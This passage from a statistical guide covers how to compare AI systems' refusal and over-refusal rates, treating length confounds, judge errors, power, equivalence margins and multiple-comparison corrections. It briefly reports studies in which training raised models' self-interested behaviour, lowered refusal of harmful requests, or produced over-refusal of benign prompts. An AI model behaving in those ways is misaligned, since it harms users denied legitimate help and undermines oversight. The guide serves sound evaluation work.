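Here the regression has no best estimate, a problem called complete separation. Making *γ* more negative (and adjusting *α* to match) always improves the fit, because the predicted probabilities move closer to 1 for the refusals and 0 for the answers. Once *γ* is negative enough, any value of *β* fits almost perfectly, so the data can't show whether A refuses more or less than B at a given length, or by how much.

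Some software prints a warning in this situation, and some prints an estimate with a very large standard error. Penalised regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, produces an estimate that looks usable but depends on the penalty. More prompts would not help if refusals stayed short and answers stayed long.

Lengths usually overlap more than this, so the regression gives an estimate, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose systems C and D refuse the same 10% of prompts. C writes 150-word refusals and 500-word answers, and D writes 30-word refusals and 150-word answers. Among responses of about 150 words, all of C's are refusals and none of D's are, so matching on length gives refusal rates of 100% and 0% instead of 10% for both.

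Checking for overlap catches only the most obvious cases. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from DatologyAI, compared the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. One of DatologyAI's own models had a median response of 3 tokens, and a competitor had a median of 626. Only 2.2% of the competitor's responses fell within the middle 80% of the DatologyAI model's response lengths. The researchers concluded that the data could not support a length-controlled comparison and left this pair out of their main results. The same check would not have flagged C and D, whose responses do overlap in length.

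Some refusals, such as the content-filter blocks that Weidener and colleagues received from Anthropic's models, have no text to match at all.

Dividing a score by the number of words can also inflate the scores of short responses. Kashif and colleagues ran several bias-detection tools on refusals, including HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words. HurtLex contains "can", and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so every refusal matched. One match makes up 5% of a 20-word refusal but 0.25% of a 400-word answer, so short refusals received high scores for offensiveness.

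Unlike response length, prompt length is fixed before the system responds, so a refusal can't change it, and controlling for it doesn't remove the behaviour being measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) grouped political prompts by length and compared how often two versions of a model refused them. One version refused more in every group, and the gap was largest for short prompts.

### Length-controlled win rates

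A widely used regression on response length comes from AlpacaEval, a different kind of benchmark. The tested model responds to 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response. Because the judge favoured longer responses, developers could raise their models' win rates by making them wordier.

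Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a correction based on logistic regression:

log-odds of a win = model term + *φ* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + instruction term.

The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The middle term represents length, where *d* is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, setting *d* to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if the two models' responses were equally long.

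To test the correction, they told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The correction greatly reduced the instruction's effect on the baseline model. For the other two models, the controlled rate still changed by about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 or 15 for the raw rate, although the change was a smaller fraction of the rate. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human judges, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07).

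Researchers still use the approach. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a similar correction built into another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2.

Two papers question the correction and its aim. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length the model was told to aim for. It also argues that many questions have no obvious right length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) objects that the regression needs both long and short responses from every model, and that the method does not check for them.

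Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer responses often contain more useful information, so removing the effect of length also removes some real quality. GPT-4's win rate fell when they repeated its response three times, but rose when they asked it for more detail. They instead propose comparing each response with a reference answer of similar length.

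None of these methods carries over directly to refusal rates, as a test by Dubois and colleagues shows. They cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and kept the full text only where it was much better than the baseline's response and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%, because short length accounted for the losses in the regression. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

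Refusals produce this pattern even when no one is trying to cheat. Most of the short responses are refusals, so a regression would attribute much of the refusing to length, and setting the length difference to zero would then remove that part from the comparison. Matching responses by length would create the false difference between C and D.

Comparing responses at equal length also makes less sense for refusals. We can reasonably ask which of two answers a judge would prefer if both had 300 words. But on a discordant prompt, one system might refuse in 40 words while the other answers in 400. Making these responses equally long would require a 400-word refusal or a 40-word answer, and the systems may never produce either.

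A win rate would not measure safety even if it were perfectly corrected. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 of clinicians' comparisons of medical answers. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Whether a response looked like a refusal explained almost none of them. Completeness may be a real merit, and the researchers do not claim to have identified causes.

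### Token limits high enough for both systems

The simplest valid control is to give both systems the same token limit, set high enough that neither system's responses are cut off. A low limit may cut off only the wordier system's responses, even though it is the same for both.

The evaluator should therefore report how often each system reached the limit. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does this for its tests on XSTest, where the limit was 1,024 tokens. In every condition shown, fewer than 6% of responses to unsafe prompts reached the limit, but in one condition 19% of responses to safe prompts did. Glass and colleagues used a much lower limit, labelling refusals from at most 100 tokens, although they allowed 1,000 when measuring the length of explanations.

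Truncation counts also let a reader calculate how much the missing text could change the refusal rate. If 12 of system A's 176 answers reached the limit and the other labels are correct, A's true refusal rate is between 12% and 18%. A limit high enough for every response to finish prevents truncation, but the judge may still mislabel long, complete responses.

### Terse and padded versions for the judge

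An evaluator can test whether length affects a judge's labels by giving the judge two versions of the same refusal, one short and one padded with words that add no information. The behaviour is identical in both, so any difference in the labels comes from the padding.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested their judge for length bias in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a study of how models lose their safety training. The judge was a language model that scored harmfulness from 1 (safest) to 5, and they suspected it might favour wordy refusals. They paired each harmful prompt with a terse refusal and a padded one, and the judge gave both versions a 1. They give no counts or example wording for this test, so readers can't tell how long the padding was.

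They also examined 998 refusals that their models wrote, which ranged from 6 to 95 words. The models had trained on three kinds of response to harmful prompts.

| Training responses | Refusals | Average length in words | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal phrases | 315 | 17 | 1.09 |
| Another model's usual responses | 331 | 26 | 1.05 |
| Explanations of the harm | 352 | 71 | 1.09 |

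The longest refusals averaged about four times the length of the shortest, but both groups had the same average score. The correlation between length and harmfulness was 0.208, so longer refusals scored as slightly more harmful. Zhang and colleagues had feared the opposite. But 96.3% of the refusals received the safest score, so the correlation depends on only about 37 responses. Longer refusals may also have contained more questionable material. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not vary length independently in this part of the study.

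This is good evidence that wordiness did not make refusals look safer to this judge, but it is weaker evidence about refusal rates, because a separate language-model check had already selected the 998 responses as refusals. Any refusal the check missed because of its length would not be among them. The models also stopped at 100 tokens, so some of the longest refusals may be incomplete, and the data contain no responses close to 600 words.

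To apply the method to over-refusal, the evaluator should also make terse and padded versions of full answers, since most responses to benign prompts are answers. If the judge changed no labels in 300 such pairs, the Wilson upper limit on the share of changes would be 1.3%, well below the 5-point gap between A and B. The test covers only the kind of padding used, so a judge that ignores harmless filler could still mislabel long answers that are full of warnings.

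### Judge errors by length band

Another approach uses the systems' own responses. People label a random sample of them as answers or refusals. Within each group, the evaluator sorts the responses into bands by length and calculates the share in each band that the judge called refusals. Every response in a group has the same true label, so differences between bands can't come from some bands containing more true refusals than others.

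Suppose the judge mislabels 1% of short answers and 6% of long ones as refusals. If 80% of A's answers are long and 20% of B's are, the judge mislabels 5% of A's answers and 2% of B's. Two systems that never refused would appear to differ by 3 points. The evaluator can use these two error rates to correct each system's refusal rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula.

Each length band needs many hand-labelled answers. Even with 100 per band, the Wilson interval for the judge's error rate is 0.2% to 5.4% if the judge makes 1 error, and 2.8% to 12.5% if it makes 6. The analysis also can't show that length causes the errors, because long answers may also have more headings, more warnings or harder topics. If the judge makes more errors on system A's long answers than on system B's, the evaluator needs separate error rates for each system.

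### Lengths within each label

Comparing the lengths of refusals and answers separately shows why two systems differ in average response length. If systems A and B both write 40-word refusals and 400-word answers, but A averages 357 words per response and B averages 375, the 18-word difference comes entirely from A refusing more often.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* gives a formula for separating these effects. Let *P* be a system's refusal rate, *R* the average length of its refusals and *L* the average length of its answers. The gap in average length between systems A and B is

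(*P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>) + *P*<sub>A</sub>(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − *P*<sub>A</sub>)(*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>).

The difference in average response length between two models can be split into parts due to refusal rate, refusal length and answer length. DatologyAI wanted to know whether its models were brief only because they refused more. On 1,129 test cases, some designed to provoke refusals, its model refused 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.2% for a model trained on different data. Its responses were 21 characters shorter on average. Shorter answers accounted for 75% of this gap and shorter refusals for 26%, while the difference in refusal rates contributed almost nothing.

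That result would not hold for every pair of systems. The first term was tiny partly because the comparison model's refusals were about as long as its answers. With 400-word answers and 40-word refusals, a 1.3-point difference in refusal rates would change the average response length by almost 5 words.

The formula relies on the judge's labels, so it cannot detect labelling errors. If the judge mislabelled some long answers as refusals, the average length of refusals would increase. Unusually long refusals are therefore worth reading to check their labels.

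### An arm told only to be longer or shorter

The evaluator can also change length by running a system again on the same prompts with an added instruction to be brief or detailed. Dubois and colleagues did this to test their win rates. The instruction causes the difference in length, and the two runs form a paired comparison.

Suppose the judge labels 24 of A's responses as refusals in the normal run and 15 in the brief run. Ten prompts change from refusal to answer and one changes the other way, so the sign test gives an exact p-value of 0.012. The instruction to be brief affected the labels, either because the judge had mistaken some long answers for refusals or because A refused less under that instruction. Reading both responses to those 11 prompts would show which explanation is right.

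If the labels hardly change, the evaluator should check whether the response lengths changed. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) found that instructions to be brief worked inconsistently across models. Its own method combines such instructions with a rule for stopping early. In tests, this method shortened responses by 62% in programming and 48% in science, but elementary mathematics answers sometimes became slightly longer. Stopping the model early shortens text more reliably, but it can cut off sentences and so bring back the truncation problem.

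A model told to be brief may drop its warnings, leave out steps or become more willing to answer. Comparing its responses with and without that instruction therefore measures the instruction's whole effect, and only some of that may be due to length.

### Neutral text of the same length

If two systems differ only in their system prompt, one prompt is usually longer, and the extra text might affect refusals regardless of its content. To test this, the evaluator can add a third arm whose prompt is as long as the longer one but has neutral content, such as a description of office opening hours. If the safety instructions raise the refusal rate and the neutral text does not, length alone is an unlikely explanation.

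*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) comes close to this design. It found that small models refused more often when a request began by saying it came from a lawyer or a supreme court. The researchers then reworded these openings, keeping the length and style the same, and tried them on 200 prompts about sexual crimes or related topics. Llama refused 11 times with one version of the lawyer opening and 12 times with the other. Apertus, another open model, refused 34 times with the original and 57 with the reworded version.

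The researchers concluded that the claim of legal authority caused the effect. Testing two versions ruled out a quirk of wording, but both were longer than the prompt without an opening, so length remains a possible cause. An opening of the same length that made no claim of authority would have tested the effect of length directly.

Researchers can also hold length constant in training experiments. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models to respond to harmful prompts in different ways, then measured how often they refused harmless ones. Models trained on explanations without a refusal statement over-refused least, but the explanations averaged 361 characters, compared with 89 for the bare refusal statements. To control for this, the study also trained models on only the first sentence of each explanation, which averaged 98 characters, and over-refusal changed little. Models trained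 on a refusal statement followed by an explanation, the longest responses at 457 characters, behaved more like those trained on the bare statement, so length alone did not explain the difference.

Even neutral text, such as a paragraph about opening hours, may distract a model or suggest a workplace setting, so the evaluator should try several neutral texts and report the results for each.

### Whether to control for length at all

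The main objection to any control for length is that users receive the responses as the system wrote them. If A writes 600-word answers, a comparison that adjusts for length describes a system nobody uses. Hu and colleagues' finding that longer responses often contain more information supports this objection.

The objection that controlling for length removes a real difference between systems is strong for preferences, because a user may reasonably like a longer answer, but weaker for refusals. A response that gives complete instructions is not a refusal just because the word "cannot" appears in its fifth paragraph. Relabelling it corrects a measurement error, so the refusal rate better describes what users received.

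Length can still affect whether users get help. If a product stops every response at 300 tokens and system A uses the first 300 for background, users never see the answer. An evaluator describing that product should keep its limit and count those responses as failures to help. A higher limit would instead show whether A goes on to answer.

Extra words may also matter less to users than evaluators expect. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to refusals did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system. This does not show that explanations are useless, and the experiment did not test long answers.

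An evaluator can report both raw and controlled refusal rates, because they measure different things. The raw rate is the share of responses that the judge labelled refusals under the stated settings. The controlled rate estimates what that share would be if the judge made no errors on long responses, or if the run used a different instruction about length.

Suppose people read the discordant responses from A and B and find that 4 of A's 14 were long answers containing an accidental match. Correcting those labels lowers A's rate from 12% to 10% and raises the exact p-value from 0.031 to 0.18. The raw figures alone would overstate the evidence against A. Reporting them alongside the corrected figures shows readers how much the result depended on the judge.

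## Sample size, null results and many comparisons

Correcting four of system A's labels raised the exact p-value from 0.031 to 0.18. The higher p-value does not show that A and B refuse equally often, because 200 prompts may be too few to detect the remaining difference. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size, and an evaluator can estimate it before running any prompts.

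### Power and discordant pairs

The sign test ignores every prompt on which the two systems agree, so its power depends on how many discordant pairs there are and how unevenly they split. Suppose A is the system that refuses in a share *q* of discordant pairs. If the true refusal rates are equal, the observed share among *m* pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√*m*, and the test rejects when the share is more than 1.96 of these standard errors from one half. For an 80% chance of passing that point, *q* must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, now using the standard error that applies at *q*, which is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*). Solving for *m* gives

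*m* = [(0.98 + 0.84√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5)]².

If the discordant pairs split 70:30, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.458, or 1.365. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 46.6, so the evaluator needs about 47 discordant pairs. If the systems disagree on 9% of prompts, the evaluator needs about 520 prompts to get that many.

*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, points out that power depends on more than the gap between two rates. All three rows below have a true gap of 3.6 percentage points.

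| Prompts with discordant results | Split | Discordant pairs needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 90:10 | 10 | about 220 |
| 9% | 70:30 | 47 | about 520 |
| 18% | 60:40 | 194 | about 1,080 |

The formula is approximate because pairs come in whole numbers. The exact test has 78% power with 47 pairs and 74% with 10.

Systems A and B had 18 discordant pairs, which gave the exact test only a 33% chance of detecting a 70:30 split. The least uneven split that reaches significance is 14 to 4, or 78:22, so if the true split were 70:30, every significant result in the same direction would exaggerate it.

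The exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, as the earlier 5-to-0 split showed. With six, the p-value is below 0.05 only if all six pairs are on the same side (p = 0.031), which would happen 12% of the time if the true split were 70:30. If two systems disagree on 1% of benign prompts, an evaluator needs 600 prompts to expect six discordant pairs.

In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published their power calculations before testing any model. They plan to compare how often models refuse matched requests that differ only in which Iraqi social group they mention. With 50 pairs of requests, 30% of them discordant, the test would have 80% power to detect a split of about 84:16 among those discordant pairs, a gap of 20 percentage points in refusal rates, but it could easily miss smaller biases.

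If the number of prompts is fixed, the evaluator can calculate the minimum detectable effect, the gap that the test would detect 80% of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a convenient approximation, where *d* is the share of prompts with discordant results:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8√(*d*/*n*).

For 200 prompts and *d* = 0.09, the minimum detectable effect is 5.9 points. The observed gap between A and B was only 5 points but was still significant, because the minimum detectable effect is not a significance threshold. Tests often miss gaps smaller than this but sometimes detect them.

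Miller gives a more general formula that allows for several responses per question. In his example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. For single refusal labels with 9% discordance, the approximation above gives about 785. Measuring rare behaviour takes far more data. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses per model.

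### Planning the number of sources

These calculations assume independent prompts. When the disagreements between A and B came from only four requests, each worded in five ways, the variance of the gap was about 4.6 times as large. With that much clustering, the required sample would rise from 520 prompts to about 2,400, or five wordings each of 480 requests. Using 520 different requests, each worded one way, would give the same power.

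*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether a small pilot can predict how much a score's standard deviation grows when the problems come from fewer sources. The main data came from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. A pilot on 15 other questions predicted that this concentration would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52.

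Both figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual pilots were off by up to about 16%. With only six questions, the error could reach 38%, so Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. Evaluators can also use the pilot's intraclass correlation to widen the confidence intervals after the evaluation. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a cluster bootstrap and about half the time for ordinary 95% intervals.

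Using few sources increases the standard deviation much more on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, drawing 40 tasks from two code repositories gave a standard deviation only 1.25 times that of 40 random tasks. Qiu measured accuracy and warns that the correlation is specific to a model and benchmark, so evaluators of refusals need their own pilot. Labels from earlier models on the same prompts can serve as this pilot. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems predicted the typical new system almost as well as results from ten.

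### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Developers often want to show that a change made no difference, for example that a smaller or cheaper version of a model refuses as often as the original. A non-significant result does not show this, because an evaluation with very few prompts would nearly always produce one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original. None included a threshold, set in advance, below which a difference would count as negligible.

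That threshold is the equivalence margin. To claim equivalence, the evaluator has to reject both a gap above the margin and a gap below minus the margin. With a 5% error rate for each one-sided test, this means the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

Non-inferiority means only that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, so it needs only one of the two tests. On benign prompts, the upper confidence limit for the difference in refusal rates (new minus old) must be below the margin. On harmful prompts, refusing less is worse, so the lower limit must be above minus the margin.

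Suppose a new version refuses 7.5% of benign prompts, the old one refuses 7%, and the margin is 2 points. The table shows the results for three sample sizes, with 90% intervals from Newcombe's method.

| Prompts | Refused by new only / old only | Exact p-value | 90% interval for the gap | At most 2 points worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 / 5 | 1.00 | −2.5 to 3.6 points | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 60 / 50 | 0.39 | −0.4 to 1.4 points | Yes |
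| 10,000 | 300 / 250 | 0.037 | 0.1 to 0.9 points | Yes |

With 200 prompts, the p-value is 1, yet the new version's refusal rate could still be 3.6 points higher. With 10,000 prompts, the new version refuses significantly more, but the difference is within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models' scores also differed significantly between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points, within the study's margin of 10.

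An evaluator who claims that a new version "refuses no more than the old version" needs to set a margin, the largest increase in refusal rate that the claim allows. Without one, the evaluator would have to show that the new version refuses less. The margin should be based on what users would tolerate. If a service receives 10,000 prompts like those tested each day, a 2-percentage-point margin accepts up to 200 extra refusals a day.

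A strict margin is expensive. Singh's formula for the number of prompts is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / margin².

With 9% discordance and a 2-point margin, this gives about 1,390 prompts, and halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula assumes the true gap is zero. If the new version's true refusal rate is 1 point higher, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin also needs four times as many prompts.

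Singh uses this formula to plan equivalence tests with 80% power, but it gives 80% power to each one-sided test separately. When the true gap is zero, both tests succeed only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the equivalence test 80% power and raises the required sample size to about 1,930 prompts. The original formula is correct for non-inferiority tests.

### Testing a model against itself

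An evaluator can check the whole procedure with a null test, which compares two runs of the same model under the same conditions. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. If many more do, the analysis understates the noise or something changed between the runs.

Kaplan did this for a method of detecting whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. The intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interested behaviour, 1 of 40 for accepting human oversight and none of 40 for refusing harmful requests. These results support the error rates, but they don't measure the effects of conditions that both runs shared. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which a null test on a single server would not reveal.

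A null result should be reported with the test's power. For example, Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of 35 harmful requests before training on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards, a fall that Kaplan describes as within the noise. With so few requests, the test could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the same training lowered its refusal rate by 31 points.

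Kaplan reports each null result with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. After training in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, the model's score for avoiding self-interested behaviour fell by 1.2 points, with a bound of 2.9. But with reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower than the comparison model, so an equivalence result applies only to the configuration tested.

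Kaplan calculated these bounds after the experiments and had not fixed the 5-point reference value beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such bounds exclusion bounds. They show which effects the data rule out, but readers must decide whether the remaining ones matter. In an earlier study of faster ways to run models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan set an equivalence margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. This makes the evidence of equivalence stronger, because Kaplan could not have chosen the margin to fit the result.

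### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing several systems, harm categories or languages makes false positives more likely. Four systems form six pairs. If none of the systems really differ and the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found about 19% in simulations, because tests that share a system are not independent. Testing ten harm categories in each of four languages takes 40 tests, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87%.

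The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by comparing each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but can detect more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*k* for *k* tests, the second with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit.

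Suppose an evaluator compares A and B on five sets of benign prompts, including the original set with its p-value of 0.031.

| p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure accepts the first two differences and stops at 0.020, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first. The guarantee holds because, when the procedure reaches the first true null hypothesis, it has not yet tested any other true null. If there are *t* true nulls in total, the limit at that point is at most 0.05/*t*, and the chance that any of their p-values falls below 0.05/*t* is at most 5%.

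The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then counts that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value as significant, which here means the first four. This suits a search for categories to investigate further, where a few false positives do little harm. Holm's procedure is better when each difference will become a published claim.

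Correcting for multiple comparisons does not always change the conclusions. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared refusals with and without tools for seven models on three data sets, and reported 21 uncorrected p-values below 0.05. All 21 remain significant under Holm's procedure, although two would not under the Bonferroni correction.

### Which tests belong together

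In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, the conclusion for one model depends on which tests the correction covers. The researchers gave four small models 1,000 benign English prompts with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". They used one-sided exact McNemar tests to detect only increases in refusals, and corrected the p-values with Holm's procedure. The p-values below are the corrected ones, so they can be compared directly with 0.05.

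| Model | Refused without opening | Refused with lawyer opening | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% | 11.1% | 0.0009 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 0.0006 |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | under 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 0.045 |

The results for the first three models are convincing. The paper's text says Qwen's increase was not significant, but its table marks it as significant. The paper also describes one correction across 20 tests, while the printed values match two separate corrections, one for the 12 English tests and one for the 8 French and German tests. If all 20 tests were corrected together, Qwen's adjusted p-value would be about 0.068.

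Holm's procedure also cannot correct a p-value that was already wrong. The researchers repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from 200 Swiss court judgments, using an opening that mentioned a supreme court. Llama's refusal rate in German rose from 25.6% to 28.5%, with an adjusted p-value of 0.018. The test treats paragraphs from the same judgment as independent, and a design effect of 2 would be enough to make the German result non-significant. The increase in English, from 19% to 69%, would easily remain significant.

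No purely statistical rule determines which comparisons belong in the family to be corrected together, so evaluators should define the family before seeing the results. *evalci* (2026), a guide to a software package, argues that the family should include every comparison made, even those left out of the report. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports corrections within each model and across four models together, so readers can see which findings depend on the choice of family.

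Naming one primary comparison in advance avoids much of the problem. The evaluator can test it at the full 5% level and label everything else exploratory. Dahir similarly treated each model's overall gap between English and Somali as a main result and the gaps within harm categories as exploratory. But a broad primary measure can miss a narrow change. In Kaplan's preliminary study, harmful training hardly changed the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions and tested again, the score fell by 12 points. The effect was still clear but smaller, as expected when a measure is chosen because its first result was large.

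### Uncertainty in rankings

A table sorted by refusal rate implicitly compares every pair of systems in it. Suppose five systems refuse 3%, 5%, 7%, 8% and 12% of the same 200 benign prompts, and each pair disagrees on about 10% of the prompts. After a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs, a gap has to exceed about 6 points to be significant. Only the gaps between the 12% system and the 3% and 5% systems are large enough.

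*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains how to turn such pairwise results into a range of possible ranks for each system. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems that clearly beat it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number it clearly beats.

| Refusal rate | Position in the table | Range of ranks |
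|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 5% | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 7% | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 8% | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 12% | 5 | 3 to 5 |

Any of the first four systems could have the lowest true refusal rate. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to avoid false precision by grouping systems with overlapping intervals into tiers. This is simpler, but systems with overlapping intervals can still have a real difference on paired prompts, and tiers can be ambiguous. Here the 7% system would share a tier with both the 3% and the 12% systems, which clearly differ from each other.

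Larger benchmarks can separate more systems, but they may not separate systems with neighbouring ranks. In an example from *evalci*, nine models answered 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were still not significant after correction. Splitting the data makes ranking harder. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages and mixed-language text, separated 48 of 78 pairs of systems overall after a strict correction. But with about 26 items per language, two systems that disagreed on a quarter of the items would need to differ by 34 points to be separated, so the benchmark does not rank systems within languages.

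## What published comparisons report, and what a reader needs

Readers can check a comparison of refusal rates only if it reports enough numbers. Three papers show how much reporting varies. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attaching an irrelevant image to a text request makes a model more likely to refuse it. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state whether they will comply or refuse before they reply, as a defence against harmful requests spread over several conversation turns. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models give unsafe responses with step-by-step reasoning on and off, then trains one model to be safer.

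| | Zhang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Latif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 prompts per condition, 300 in a follow-up | 500 to 1,400 conversations per safety test | 1,640 prompts in the survey, 200 in the training test |
| Responses per prompt | One | One | One in the survey, eight in the training test |
| Interval for one rate | Wilson | Wilson, printed as ± half its width | Wilson in the survey |
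| Paired results | Discordant counts, exact McNemar test, Newcombe interval | Separate intervals | Exact McNemar test, paired bootstrap |
| Check on the judge | Two other judges and 100 human labels | Five other judges | Other judges |
| Response length | 16,384-token limit, full benign responses released | 2,048-token limit per reply in training | 8,192-token limit in the training test, missing answers counted |

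All three comparisons give their sample sizes, so a reader can recompute the Wilson interval for a single rate. But a sample size may count responses rather than prompts. For example, the RefusalBench leaderboard from Weidener and colleagues gives the benign sample as 235, which is five responses to each of 47 prompts.

Missing responses can also change a rate. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, a small model called VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of 1,200 harmful prompts. Its 140 unsafe answers were 18.3% of its final answers but 11.7% of the prompts. Dividing by all prompts counts every missing answer as safe, although a model that never finishes has not refused. Readers therefore need both the number of prompts and the number of final answers.

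Latif and colleagues also found that a second run could change their ranking of models. They tested the same trained models twice at temperature 0, with the same recorded settings. One model's unsafe rate was 3 points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. They therefore based their main analysis on eight responses per prompt and estimated the difference at −0.2 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 1.6.

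### Recomputing one result

Zhang and colleagues used the same image file for every prompt in a condition, so the image could not contain information about any particular request. On 100 benign prompts from OR-Bench, attaching a blank white canvas raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 34%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly changed, going from 16% to 13%.

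The paper then compares a black canvas with a white one of the same size. Flash-Lite's refusals were discordant on 22 prompts, and it refused all 22 with the black canvas only. The paper gives an exact p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ and an interval of 13.7 to 29.7 percentage points for the difference in refusal rates.

The p-value depends only on the discordant counts. It is the chance that 22 fair coins all land the same way, 2/2²², which matches the printed value. Calculating the interval also requires the refusal rate for each colour, which the paper gives in another table as an increase over the rate without an image. Together, the two tables give all four counts.

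| | White: refused | White: answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black: refused** | 34 | 22 | 56 |
| **Black: answered** | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| **Total** | 34 | 66 | 100 |

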